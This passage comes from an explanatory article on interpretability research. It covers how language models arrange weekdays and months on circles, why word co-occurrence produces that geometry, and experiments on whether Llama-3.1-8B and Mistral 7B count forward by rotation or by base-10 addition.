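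$$1 + 2\,(0.5\cos\varphi + 0.2\cos 2\varphi + 0.1\cos 3\varphi) = 1 + 2\,(0.312 - 0.045 - 0.090) = 1.35.$$

The same steps work for $\sin\theta$ and give the same eigenvalue. They also work for waves that go up and down two or three times in a week.

| Pattern over the week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.60 | none after centring |
| One wave, sine and cosine | 1.35 each | 61.6% |
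| Two waves, sine and cosine | 0.54 each | 24.6% |
| Three waves, sine and cosine | 0.30 each | 13.8% |

The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every day the same coordinate, so PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The next two patterns give each day the coordinates $0.62\cos\theta$ and $0.62\sin\theta$. These points form a regular heptagon in calendar order, with neighbouring days 0.54 apart.

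The symmetry alone guarantees circles but not calendar order. If days three steps apart had a similarity of 0.5 and neighbouring days only 0.1, the largest pair after the constant would have two waves. The days would still lie on a circle, but Thursday and Friday would be next to Monday. Calendar order appears because nearby days occur together more often than distant ones.

### The same calculation for a list with two ends

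If we cut the cycle between the last item and the first, the seven items form an open chain and can be up to six steps apart. Suppose the similarities stay the same for distances up to three and are zero for anything farther. The items at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so the step that gave every item the same factor no longer works. The leading patterns are still waves, the kind PCA often produces for a gradual sequence, but they do not repeat after the last item.

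After centring, plotting the first two against each other gives a horseshoe. Its ends curl towards each other without meeting.

| In the two leading components | Closed cycle | Open chain |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1.35 and 1.35 | 1.70 and 1.14 |
| Distance between neighbours | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.58 |
| Distance from last item to first | 0.54 | 1.11 |
| Angle between neighbours | 51° | 26° to 58° |
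| Angle from last item to first | 51° | 97° |

In a true cycle, the two leading eigenvalues are equal and the step across the boundary is like every other step. An open chain that bends round has unequal leading eigenvalues, a gap between its ends that is much wider than any step, and items that crowd together near the ends. Gupta and colleagues report that neighbouring weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B are 44 to 60 degrees apart, which is much closer to the cycle.

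The flat picture exaggerates some of these differences. Measured in all six dimensions of the open chain, all neighbours are exactly 1 apart, even near the ends, and the first and last items are 1.41 apart.

Real text could also lie between the two cases. Suppose writers treat the week partly as a list, so that the similarity of Sunday and Monday is 0.3 while that of other neighbouring days is still 0.5. Sunday and Monday would then be 1.18 apart in the full space, and all other neighbours would still be 1 apart. A small gap at the boundary may therefore accurately reflect how people write about the week, and does not mean that the model has failed to represent the week as a cycle.

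### Months in Wikipedia and in a language model

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for cycles of any length and any function $C$. For a cycle of $m$ items, with item $j$ at angle $\theta_j = 2\pi j/m$, the embedding is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\bigl(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\theta_j,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\theta_j,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2\theta_j,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2\theta_j,\ \dots\bigr),$$

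where $\lambda_n$ is the eigenvalue of the pattern with $n$ waves. (When $m$ is even, the fastest pattern has no partner.) They prove a separate result for open chains in which $C$ falls exponentially, and it gives an open loop.

To check the assumption about text, they counted pairs of words within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. The entries for months depended mainly on the interval between the two months and fitted an exponential decline well. The one clear exception was how strongly a month co-occurs with itself. This matters little, because changing the 1 in the weekday example to any other number would shift all the eigenvalues by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

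The faster waves explain why the circle isn't flat. With an exponential decline on a finely divided cycle, the variance of the pair with two waves, relative to the pair with one, is

$$\frac{1+\pi^2\sigma^2}{1+4\pi^2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly similarity declines, in units of half a cycle. This ratio is always more than a quarter, so the faster pair should be visible in the third dimension. And since $\cos 2\theta = \cos^2\theta - \sin^2\theta$, a third coordinate of this kind bends the circle into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringle crisp. The undulation of the months along the third principal component is thus part of the prediction.

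The theorem applies to word embeddings, not to transformers, whose vectors for a word change with its context. To test whether its predictions also hold in a language model, Karkada and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is June" and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for the months formed the predicted circle, and those for the years 1700 to 2020 formed the open curve predicted for a list with two ends.

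This agreement is good evidence that the account extends beyond word2vec, but the fit isn't exact. The real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The simplest form of the theory rules out negative eigenvalues, though a more general form allows them. Calculations with the simplest form correctly predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually get their absolute size wrong. The measurements covered months and years but not weekdays, so the main evidence for weekdays comes from other work.

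*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theorem to other kinds of symmetry. The simplest case of the extended theorem is the twelve months. It also covers the major and minor chords in music, for which the same reasoning gives the circle of fifths.

### The circle without the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends only on how the months occur with one another. They set every month–month entry in the matrix to zero, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they changed the matrix, not the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still lay in a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

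This is because other words are also tied to the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" and "January" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". The vectors for "December" and "January" both have to be similar to the vector for "ski", which also makes them similar to each other. With 25,000 dimensions, the embeddings could also fit the deleted entries, but 1,000 dimensions hold only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix. The month–month entries are 144 out of 625 million, while the seasonal pattern involves many words.

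The researchers describe this with a model in which the time of year $t$ affects every seasonal word:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of year at which word $i$ is most common, and $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of words $i$ and $j$ depends only on $t_i - t_j$. The model therefore yields the symmetry that the basic theorem assumes.

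A smaller test supports this. The months again formed a circle when the matrix contained only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, with the month–month entries still set to zero. They were in no clear order when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. As more seasonal words were added, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number.

Weekdays may not have the same support from other words. Some words, such as "church" and "weekend", do depend on the day, but probably far fewer than depend on the season. Deleting the weekdays' own entries might therefore damage their circle more than deleting the months' entries damages theirs, but Karkada and colleagues did not test this.

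### Sharing space instead of avoiding interference

Researchers had usually explained the arrangement of features by interference. A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and an active feature also slightly activates others. In this explanation, the interference is noise, and training arranges the features to keep it small. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised this explanation, already reported that correlated features sometimes merge, and suggested that this might be behaviour similar to PCA.

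*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, develops that hint. They trained a small network called an autoencoder to compress a list of which words appear in a passage and then rebuild the list. Each passage was 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and the list covered 10,000 common words. The network's estimate for word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\, f_j + b_i\Bigr),$$

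where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is a constant. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference from other words.

This interference can help when words are correlated. "December" often occurs in the same passages as "Christmas", so if their directions are similar, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is likely to be there. Given "Christmas" alone, the network rebuilt it at only 0.2 of its full strength, but interference from other words improved the estimate in 81 percent of the test passages that contained it. Listing all twelve months in a passage barely changes the estimate for "Christmas", because directions spread evenly around a circle add up to zero, so the months' effects nearly cancel.

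The months formed a circle in this network, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they belong to. PCA on the raw word lists gave the same circle, so the arrangement came from the data. Weekdays formed a circle in a second collection, the web pages of OpenWebText. A small transformer trained to recall which words it had already seen also arranged the months in a circle.

Whether the network forms a circle also depends on how many dimensions it has. On artificial data with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the network used a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it placed features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. In the networks trained on text, the months' circle also faded as the number of dimensions grew. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours shared directions because they need smaller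 weights overall.

This seems to conflict with the theorem, in which the circle persists when the embeddings have as many dimensions as they need. The results differ because the models learn to do different things. Word embeddings learn vectors whose similarities match co-occurrence, so extra dimensions only improve the match. The autoencoder learns to recover each word separately, and with enough dimensions it does best by keeping the words apart. A language model has to identify individual tokens and use context, and it has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so we would expect tokens to share some dimensions, though neither model predicts exactly how much.

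Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly formed sensible clusters. A network can therefore place a word correctly among related words before it can identify that word reliably.

### Distances along the curve

An account based on co-occurrence predicts more than the order of the items, because similarity should fall with distance in a regular way. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask when distances along the curve match distances in the concept itself. They assume that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine similarity of the representations is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$. Vectors of length 1 with cosine $g(d^2)$ have a squared distance of

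$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

since $g(0)=1$. Each short step therefore has a length of $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times $d$. Adding up short steps gives their theorem: the length of any path along the curve is the length of the matching path in the concept, times the same constant.

Distance along the arc of the circle is proportional to the number of days between two weekdays, but straight-line distance is not. Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is along the arc, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line.

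Modell and colleagues tested the prediction by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest routes between points through these links. For the dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the lengths of these routes had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the calendar. They found this agreement only after reducing the vectors to a few principal components, and a single false link across the loop can cause large errors. The result is good evidence that the dates form a closed loop with roughly even spacing, but it does not rule out that the model encodes other information about dates.

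Even spacing was a poor fit for GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century. A logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, gave a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the even one had failed, so the correlation somewhat overstates the fit. The result still shows that representations can preserve the order of a sequence without spacing its items evenly.

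This theorem is harder to apply to the weekdays because it concerns continuous paths, and the steps between seven days are not short. For Mistral 7B, Modell and colleagues report only that the days and months bend into a third component, as expected from the saddle.

### Giving the weekdays a new order

These statistics all come from training text, but a prompt can have its own. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed words on an invented ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long prompt made of neighbouring pairs from it. When the words were unrelated, such as "apple" and "sand", their activations rearranged as the prompt got longer, and in the deeper layers the first two principal components showed the invented ring.

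Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a ring in a new order, linking days that aren't neighbours in the calendar. In layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, which the model had learned in training, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, given enough context, the model learned to predict which days were linked in the new order.

The ring in the third and fourth components could have been there before the model read any of the prompt's pairs, if the new order happened to step through the week three days at a time. In the worked example, the pair with two waves per week also forms a ring, and neighbouring points on it are three days apart in the calendar. Most new orders would not match that ring, and the model's rising accuracy is separate evidence that it learned the links. A plot of the same components without the prompt would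 show whether the ring was already there.

When the words in the same study formed a square grid, the activations reproduced the middle of the grid well but squeezed its borders. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a random walk on a grid visits the middle more often. Karkada and colleagues' theory of open grids also predicts squeezed borders, even when similarity depends only on distance. Both effects may be present, so crowding near an end is weak evidence that the end items appeared less often in the model's data.

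### Where text breaks the symmetry

The assumption that only the interval matters is an approximation, and "May" is the clearest exception. It is also a verb, so its co-occurrences mix two meanings. Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they computed the leading components of their Wikipedia embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own was out of place in every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer as the model used the context. Fixed word embeddings can't use context, and the theory doesn't explain how the transformer uses it to reduce the distortion.

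The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the events of those years together. The week is probably irregular too, since "Saturday and Sunday" is a common phrase and both days are associated with leisure, sport and closed offices. If their similarity in the worked example were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the distance between them in the full space would be 0.77 instead of 1. If co-occurrence explains the weekday ring in a model, the ring should be somewhat uneven, and measured co-occurrences should predict which days lie closer together.

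Training a transformer on altered text would be a more direct test. Fu and colleagues did this for numbers by swapping and redrawing them. Doing the same with weekdays, for example by exchanging "Tuesday" and "Friday" at random in half of the documents, would show whether the ring changes as the statistics predict. Editing a matrix of word counts can't show this, because a transformer also learns from word order and longer contexts.

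### What co-occurrence can't supply

The same shape can arise without correlations in the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network trained to add numbers modulo 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers appeared together more often than others, but the network still arranged them in circles. The network used these circles to do the addition. Keeping only the directions for the relevant sines and cosines left accuracy at 94 percent, while removing just those directions reduced it to 3 percent. A circle of weekdays in a language model could come from word statistics, or it could form because it helps with a calculation. Later layers could also use a circle that came from word statistics.

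Co-occurrence also can't explain why Mistral 7B is much better than GPT-2 at counting forward, since both have circles of days and months. Even a model that can count may not use its circle to add. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 despite having a circle of months.

The statistics in the theorem don't contain the direction of the week either, because a passage counts the same whether "Monday" comes shortly before "Tuesday" or shortly after it. Reversing the word order of every document would make "Tuesday" tend to come before "Monday", but the matrix and the circle would stay the same. The circle places Sunday and Tuesday equally close to Monday, so a model has to learn from word order which of them comes next.

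## Counting forward by several days or months: does the model use the circle?

Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama-3.1-8B does not count forward by moving around its circle of weekdays, although they call this rotation hypothesis a natural one. Under the hypothesis, a model that has learned which way the week runs would answer "What day is three days after Friday?" by starting at Friday and going three sevenths of the way round to Monday. The hypothesis rests on an analogy with small networks trained only on modular addition, which compute with circles. Language models arrange days and months in circles, so they might compute with them too.

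### Addition by rotation in small networks

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues and then Zhong and colleagues worked out how small transformers compute $a + b \pmod m$ when trained only on that task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. An angle of 370 degrees is the same as one of 10 degrees, so the network doesn't need to subtract $m$. For days of the week, with Monday at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7 degrees. Adding three days, or 154.3 degrees, gives 360 degrees, which is Monday again.

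A network stores the cosine and sine of an angle, not the angle itself, so it needs the formula

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and the matching one for the sine. Both contain products of the two inputs, which call for a nonlinear part of the network such as the MLP. The network then gives each candidate answer a score, the cosine of the angle between the candidate and $x+y$. The right answer scores 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers next to it score 0.998, so the network repeats the sum on several circles that turn at different speeds, and the right answer is the only one that scores 1 on all of them. For weekdays one circle might be enough, because the neighbouring days score only 0.62.

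This method is called the "clock". Zhong and colleagues also found a variant called the "pizza", which starts from the point halfway between the two inputs. That point lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum of the inputs.

The evidence for these circles is causal, as it was for the network that added numbers modulo 113. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes networks in which five wave patterns in the MLP's activations, plus the average, were sufficient and necessary for the solution.

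Those networks had nothing else to learn, but a language model also learns ordinary addition and could use it for the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Moving around the circle reaches February without computing 14 or converting it, so the two methods leave different traces in the model.

### Moving the starting day around the circle

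The main evidence for rotation comes from Engels and colleagues, who studied weekday and month sums that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B mostly got right. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the valid options.

The researchers then tested whether moving a day's point on the circle would change the answer:

1. They collected the activations at the starting day, such as "Monday", and reduced them to five principal components.
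2. Within these, they fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle.
3. They replaced the activation with one whose point on the circle belonged to a different day. Everything outside the circle they set to its average over all prompts.
4. They measured how the logit of the original answer changed relative to the logit of the answer for the new day.

The new point came from the formula for a circle, not from running the model on another prompt, so the only information about the new day was its position on the circle. Trying every other starting day or month for every prompt gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

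For comparison, they also replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replaced only the five principal components, or replaced the whole activation with the average activation. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation and usually worked better than replacing the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the starting day to the end of the prompt.

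Some of the circle intervention's advantage over the five-component baseline may come from erasing the original day. In the circle intervention, the researchers replaced the activation outside the circle with its average, but in the baseline they replaced only the five components, so the rest of the activation could still carry the original day.

The intervention also worked in layer 8 of Mistral 7B when the researchers used a weekday plane found without labels, by clustering the entries of a sparse autoencoder. On average, the original answer's logit ended up 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. The clustered plane transferred better between layers. In layer 6 it gave a gap of 2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect there. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on overfitting the probe.

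They also placed points inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from the center between zero and twice the radius. The pattern of Mistral 7B's answers implied that the angle encodes the day.

Later layers use the point on the circle to determine the starting day, so Engels and colleagues were right about the input when they summed up these results on a conference poster as "Yes, the circle is causal!" But the experiment provides little evidence about how the model adds the count. The model might read "Friday" from the circle as 5, add 3 to get 8, and convert 8 to Monday. Moving Friday's point to Tuesday would then change the answer to Friday, just as it would if the model added the count by rotating the point around the circle.

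The models' mistakes don't settle the matter either. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were one month early. A rotation that stops a little short would produce such errors, but so would a sum that is too low by one.

### A circle for the answer

Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce it. The main principal components showed no circle there, because the activations also carry the starting day and the count. They then used regression to remove everything that depended on either input alone. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the remaining activations formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer day. They suggest that late MLP layers may use something like the clock or pizza algorithm.

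Rotation would produce such a circle, but so could any other method. Once a model has computed that the answer is Monday, it may represent Monday as a point on a circle, as it usually does. To tell whether the model used rotation, we need to know what it represents just before the answer appears.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, ran the same kinds of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering the starting month towards another month, at the token that named it, affected the answer mainly in about the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the answer directly, at the last token, worked mainly in the last third. They found the same pattern for months, weekdays and a 12-hour clock, so the three models at least process these prompts in roughly the same order. The addition must happen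 before the late layers in which the answer can be changed directly.

### Where Llama-3.1-8B combines the inputs

Feucht and colleagues looked for the computation that does the addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". For counts of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 percent of the questions about months, 92 percent of those about weekdays and 97 percent of those about hours.

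Their main tool was distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small subspace of the activations that carries one variable, such as the starting month. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If a subspace carries the starting month, copying its contents from the October prompt into the April prompt should produce "December", two months after October. The patched activation is

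$$h = h_o + R R^{\top}(h_c - h_o),$$

where $h_o$ comes from the prompt being changed, $h_c$ from the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Training adjusts $R$ until the patch gives the expected answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The share of test pairs on which it does so is the interchange intervention accuracy.

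The researchers trained a separate search for every task, variable and layer, using 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing. All of them were prompts that the model answers correctly. The subspaces had at most 8 dimensions for weekdays and months and 16 for hours and plain addition, out of 4,096. These are the accuracies at the last token in layer 18:

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Count, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
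|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

(For plain addition, the "starting item" and "count" are the two numbers.)

After the layer 18 MLP, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and the answer becomes available for patching. This MLP therefore seems to combine the inputs. The timing fits other patching experiments, in which the count reaches the last token around layer 15 and the starting day seems to arrive around layer 18.

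A search that optimises a subspace may find one the model doesn't normally use, so high accuracy on one task would be only moderate evidence. Four separately trained searches point to the same layer, which is more convincing, especially since plain addition has no cycle.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found it at the starting day or month throughout the layers. But at the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

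This failed search is the weakest part of their argument. The probe used only the top five principal components, and a circle in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B could lie outside them. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues saw the answer's circle only after removing the effects of the starting day and the count. Patching between tasks gives better evidence against rotation.

### Exchanging sums between arithmetic and the calendar

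If the model answers month questions with ordinary addition, "6+8=" and "six months after August" should both put the same representation of 14 into the residual stream after layer 18. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching in both directions between the two tasks, within their combined answer subspaces.

After a patch from "6+8=" into a month question, the expected answer was "February", regardless of the question. Patches from addition problems gave the expected answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about as high as the model's ordinary accuracy on sums of the same size. The later layers can evidently take a number from an arithmetic problem and turn it into a month.

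Patching from month questions into addition prompts is the stronger test, because it exposes the sum before the model converts it to a month. For "six months after August", the patched model should print "14". It printed the expected sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as "114". The researchers suggest these occur because month sums are always small, so representing the hundreds digit would serve no purpose. The patch never made the model print a month.

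After patching, the model printed different numbers for questions with the same answer, depending on the sum. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model printed 3 for one and 15 for the other. Both sums have the same position on a circle of twelve months, so that position alone can't explain the difference.

It is simpler to suppose that the vector already encoded 15 than that the model used rotation and kept a separate count of completed turns. With a separate count, the model would need to convert "March, after one full turn" into "15" in the middle of an arithmetic prompt that has nothing to do with months.

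The wrong answers are even harder to explain by rotation. On month questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October" (10 + 20 = 30), patching revealed the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, a step that pure rotation doesn't have.

### Fourier features and 28 neurons

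These experiments show that the model represents a number, but not in what form. Feucht and colleagues looked for Fourier features, pairs of directions that encode the sine and cosine of a number for one period. They trained linear probes for every whole-number period up to 150 on plain addition prompts. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-10 number system. When they applied these probes to month, weekday and hour questions, the activations again lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model did not use the natural periods of 12, 7 and 24 for the sum.

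To find the neurons that write these features, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output pointed strongly into the answer subspace for plain addition. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons. The same test picked out 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28. It also picked out 26 for hours, all but one of them among the 28.

To see how much depends on these neurons, the researchers set their activations to zero, and then did the reverse, setting every other neuron in that MLP to zero. These are the accuracies for counts of up to one cycle:

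| Task | Unaltered model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of that MLP's contribution on all four tasks. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing on the calendar tasks, so it doesn't rely on them alone to find the answer. Other layers may contribute to the sum, or the model may have memorised some of the answers.

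The neurons fall into groups by period. Those in the period-10 group, for example, respond in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and they write to the period-10 circle. One of them responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 as to seven months after June. Its response follows the sum, which is 13 in both cases, and not the position on the cycle, which is just over a full turn for months and just over half a turn on a 24-hour clock.

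Adding angles requires multiplication, and the structure of the MLP helps with this. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting item and the other mainly on the count. For example, one neuron combines a signal for starting hours that are multiples of five with a signal for counts such as six and eleven, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Each neuron does only part of the addition, and the outputs of a group of neurons add up to a vector that points to the right place on the group's circle.

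Llama-3.1-8B therefore does something very similar to the small networks. It adds angles, but on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 instead of the periods of 7 or 12 in the rotation hypothesis.

### From August to February

We can now follow "What month is six months after August?" through the model. At the token "August", the months lie on a circle. Attention heads bring "six" to the last token around layer 15 and August around layer 18, where the model treats August as 8. The MLP of layer 18 then adds 6 and 8 on each of its circles:

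| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Angle for the sum | Sums up to 24 with this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The period-20 circle can distinguish 4 (April) from 14 (February), which the period-10 circle can't. It would be enough on its own if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 18 degrees apart on it, and the smaller periods help separate them. When the researchers removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to months next to the right one.

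In later layers, the model converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed that this conversion happens but did not study how. The circle of months reappears at the last token a few layers later, before the model produces the answer.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two sets of experiments fit together if the model uses the circle of months to represent the starting month and later the answer, but represents the sum in between as a number. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the starting month's token in early layers, before the model adds anything. Feucht and colleagues found the number at the last token in layer 18. Engels and colleagues found the circle for the answer in layer 25, after Llama-3.1-8B would have finished adding.

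On this account, the model has to convert August's position on the circle into the number 8 in a form it can add. No weighted sum of the cosine and sine for a period of 12 gives those for periods of 5 or 10, so the conversion must involve a nonlinear step. Engels and colleagues report that the MLPs at the starting token contribute to the answer, and these MLPs could perform the conversion. Alternatively, the token's activation may contain both the circle and the number 8 from an early layer onward. The circle would then be sufficient when researchers average everything else away, but the model might normally use the number. Neither group tested this.

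The largest gap is that the two groups studied different models. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B and do not claim that their mechanism exists in other models. Llama 3 8B probably doesn't differ much from its close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, but Mistral 7B might really rotate. Patching from "6+8=" into one of Mistral's month questions would help test this, as would checking whether Mistral distinguishes a sum of 3 from a sum of 15.

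There are reasons to expect other models to use addition too. Levy and Geva found that Mistral 7B has base-10 digit features for ordinary numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which language models represented numbers with periodic features or a helix and used these representations for addition. In one of those studies, attention layers handled the short periods and MLPs handled the rough size of the answer, so the details may vary between models even if the general method doesn't.

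Feucht and colleagues also tried to steer answers by changing the Fourier features directly. For "What month is four months after March?", where the sum is 7, they moved the features to the angles for 6, expecting "June" instead of "July". On average, this worked for all four tasks, although the probes had learned the features from plain addition. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and even then steering had little effect on some prompts. It worked easily for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January".

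A change that large produces activations that the model never encounters in ordinary use. The answer's move to the intended month is still informative, since damage alone wouldn't be expected to favour June. But the experiment shows only that later layers can read these features, not that they normally depend on them alone. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, acknowledges in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that this leaves the account incomplete. The patching between tasks and the neuron experiments don't have the problem of oversized changes, because the patches use values that the model itself produced and the ablations add nothing to the activations.

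### Training the number circles directly

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the account differently. If the model adds with base-10 circles, making those circles more regular should improve its answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harder month questions, with sums of up to 96, and it got 36.3 percent of them right.

They first trained a small set of additional weights to give the correct month, using only questions with sums of up to 24. Accuracy over the full range rose to 71.9 percent. The training did not target circles, but the fit of the activations to the base-10 circles in layer 18 improved by an average of 0.23 in $R^2$, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. There would be little reason for the base-10 fit to improve most if the model solved these questions by rotating around a circle of months.

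A second experiment trained the model only to place the starting month and the count at the ideal points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, without ever showing it a correct answer. Accuracy rose to 73.3 percent, about the same as with ordinary training.

However, the regular circles alone were not enough to produce the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only these circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy went from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, no better than copying a random subspace of the same size. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training the circles had therefore also changed something else that the answer depends on.

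This result might partly reflect where the original model goes wrong. In many of the failures that Feucht and colleagues examined, the model computed the sum correctly but failed to convert it to a month, and tidier inputs to the addition would not fix that. Training might have improved the conversion as a side effect, perhaps by changing parts of the activation that the probes don't capture. Whatever the reason, the circles that linear probes find are only part of what the model uses to answer these questions.

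### Mod-10 features and the next day

The circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 resemble the mod-10 features Gould and colleagues found in the vectors that successor heads read. Both give August something in common with 8 and 18. They are also closely related mathematically, because any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, plus a constant. Ten separate directions for the ten last digits can therefore contain circles with periods of 10 and 5 and a line that separates odd from even. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only for whole-number periods, so they could not have found circles with periods of 10/3 or 5/2.

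This doesn't show that the features are the same. The successor-head results come mainly from Pythia-1.4B and concern isolated tokens after the first layer's MLP, while the addition features appear at the last token in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing the two within one model would show whether the addition neurons read the same directions as a successor head.

Naming the next day and counting forward three days probably require different mechanisms. A successor head always takes the same step, so it needs no count. To answer "three days after Monday", a model has to combine the starting day with the count, both of which can vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, multiplication inside the MLP does this. Repeated successor steps are a poor explanation for larger counts, because stepping from month to month would not produce an intermediate number such as 14 or 30.

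The model could use either route for "one day after Monday". Feucht and colleagues included counts of one, so the addition neurons may be involved even there. In their analysis of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues used a separate term, labelled "tomorrow", for prompts with a count of one. This shows that the activations on those prompts differ from the rest, which would fit a special route for the next day but doesn't establish one.

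Engels and colleagues also found that attention heads before layer 25 wrote almost nothing about the answer beyond what the starting day and the count each explained separately. This supports the view that MLPs do the adding, but it doesn't rule out a successor head. The output of a head that reads "Monday" and writes "Tuesday" depends only on the starting day, so the regression would not distinguish it from a head that copies the day.

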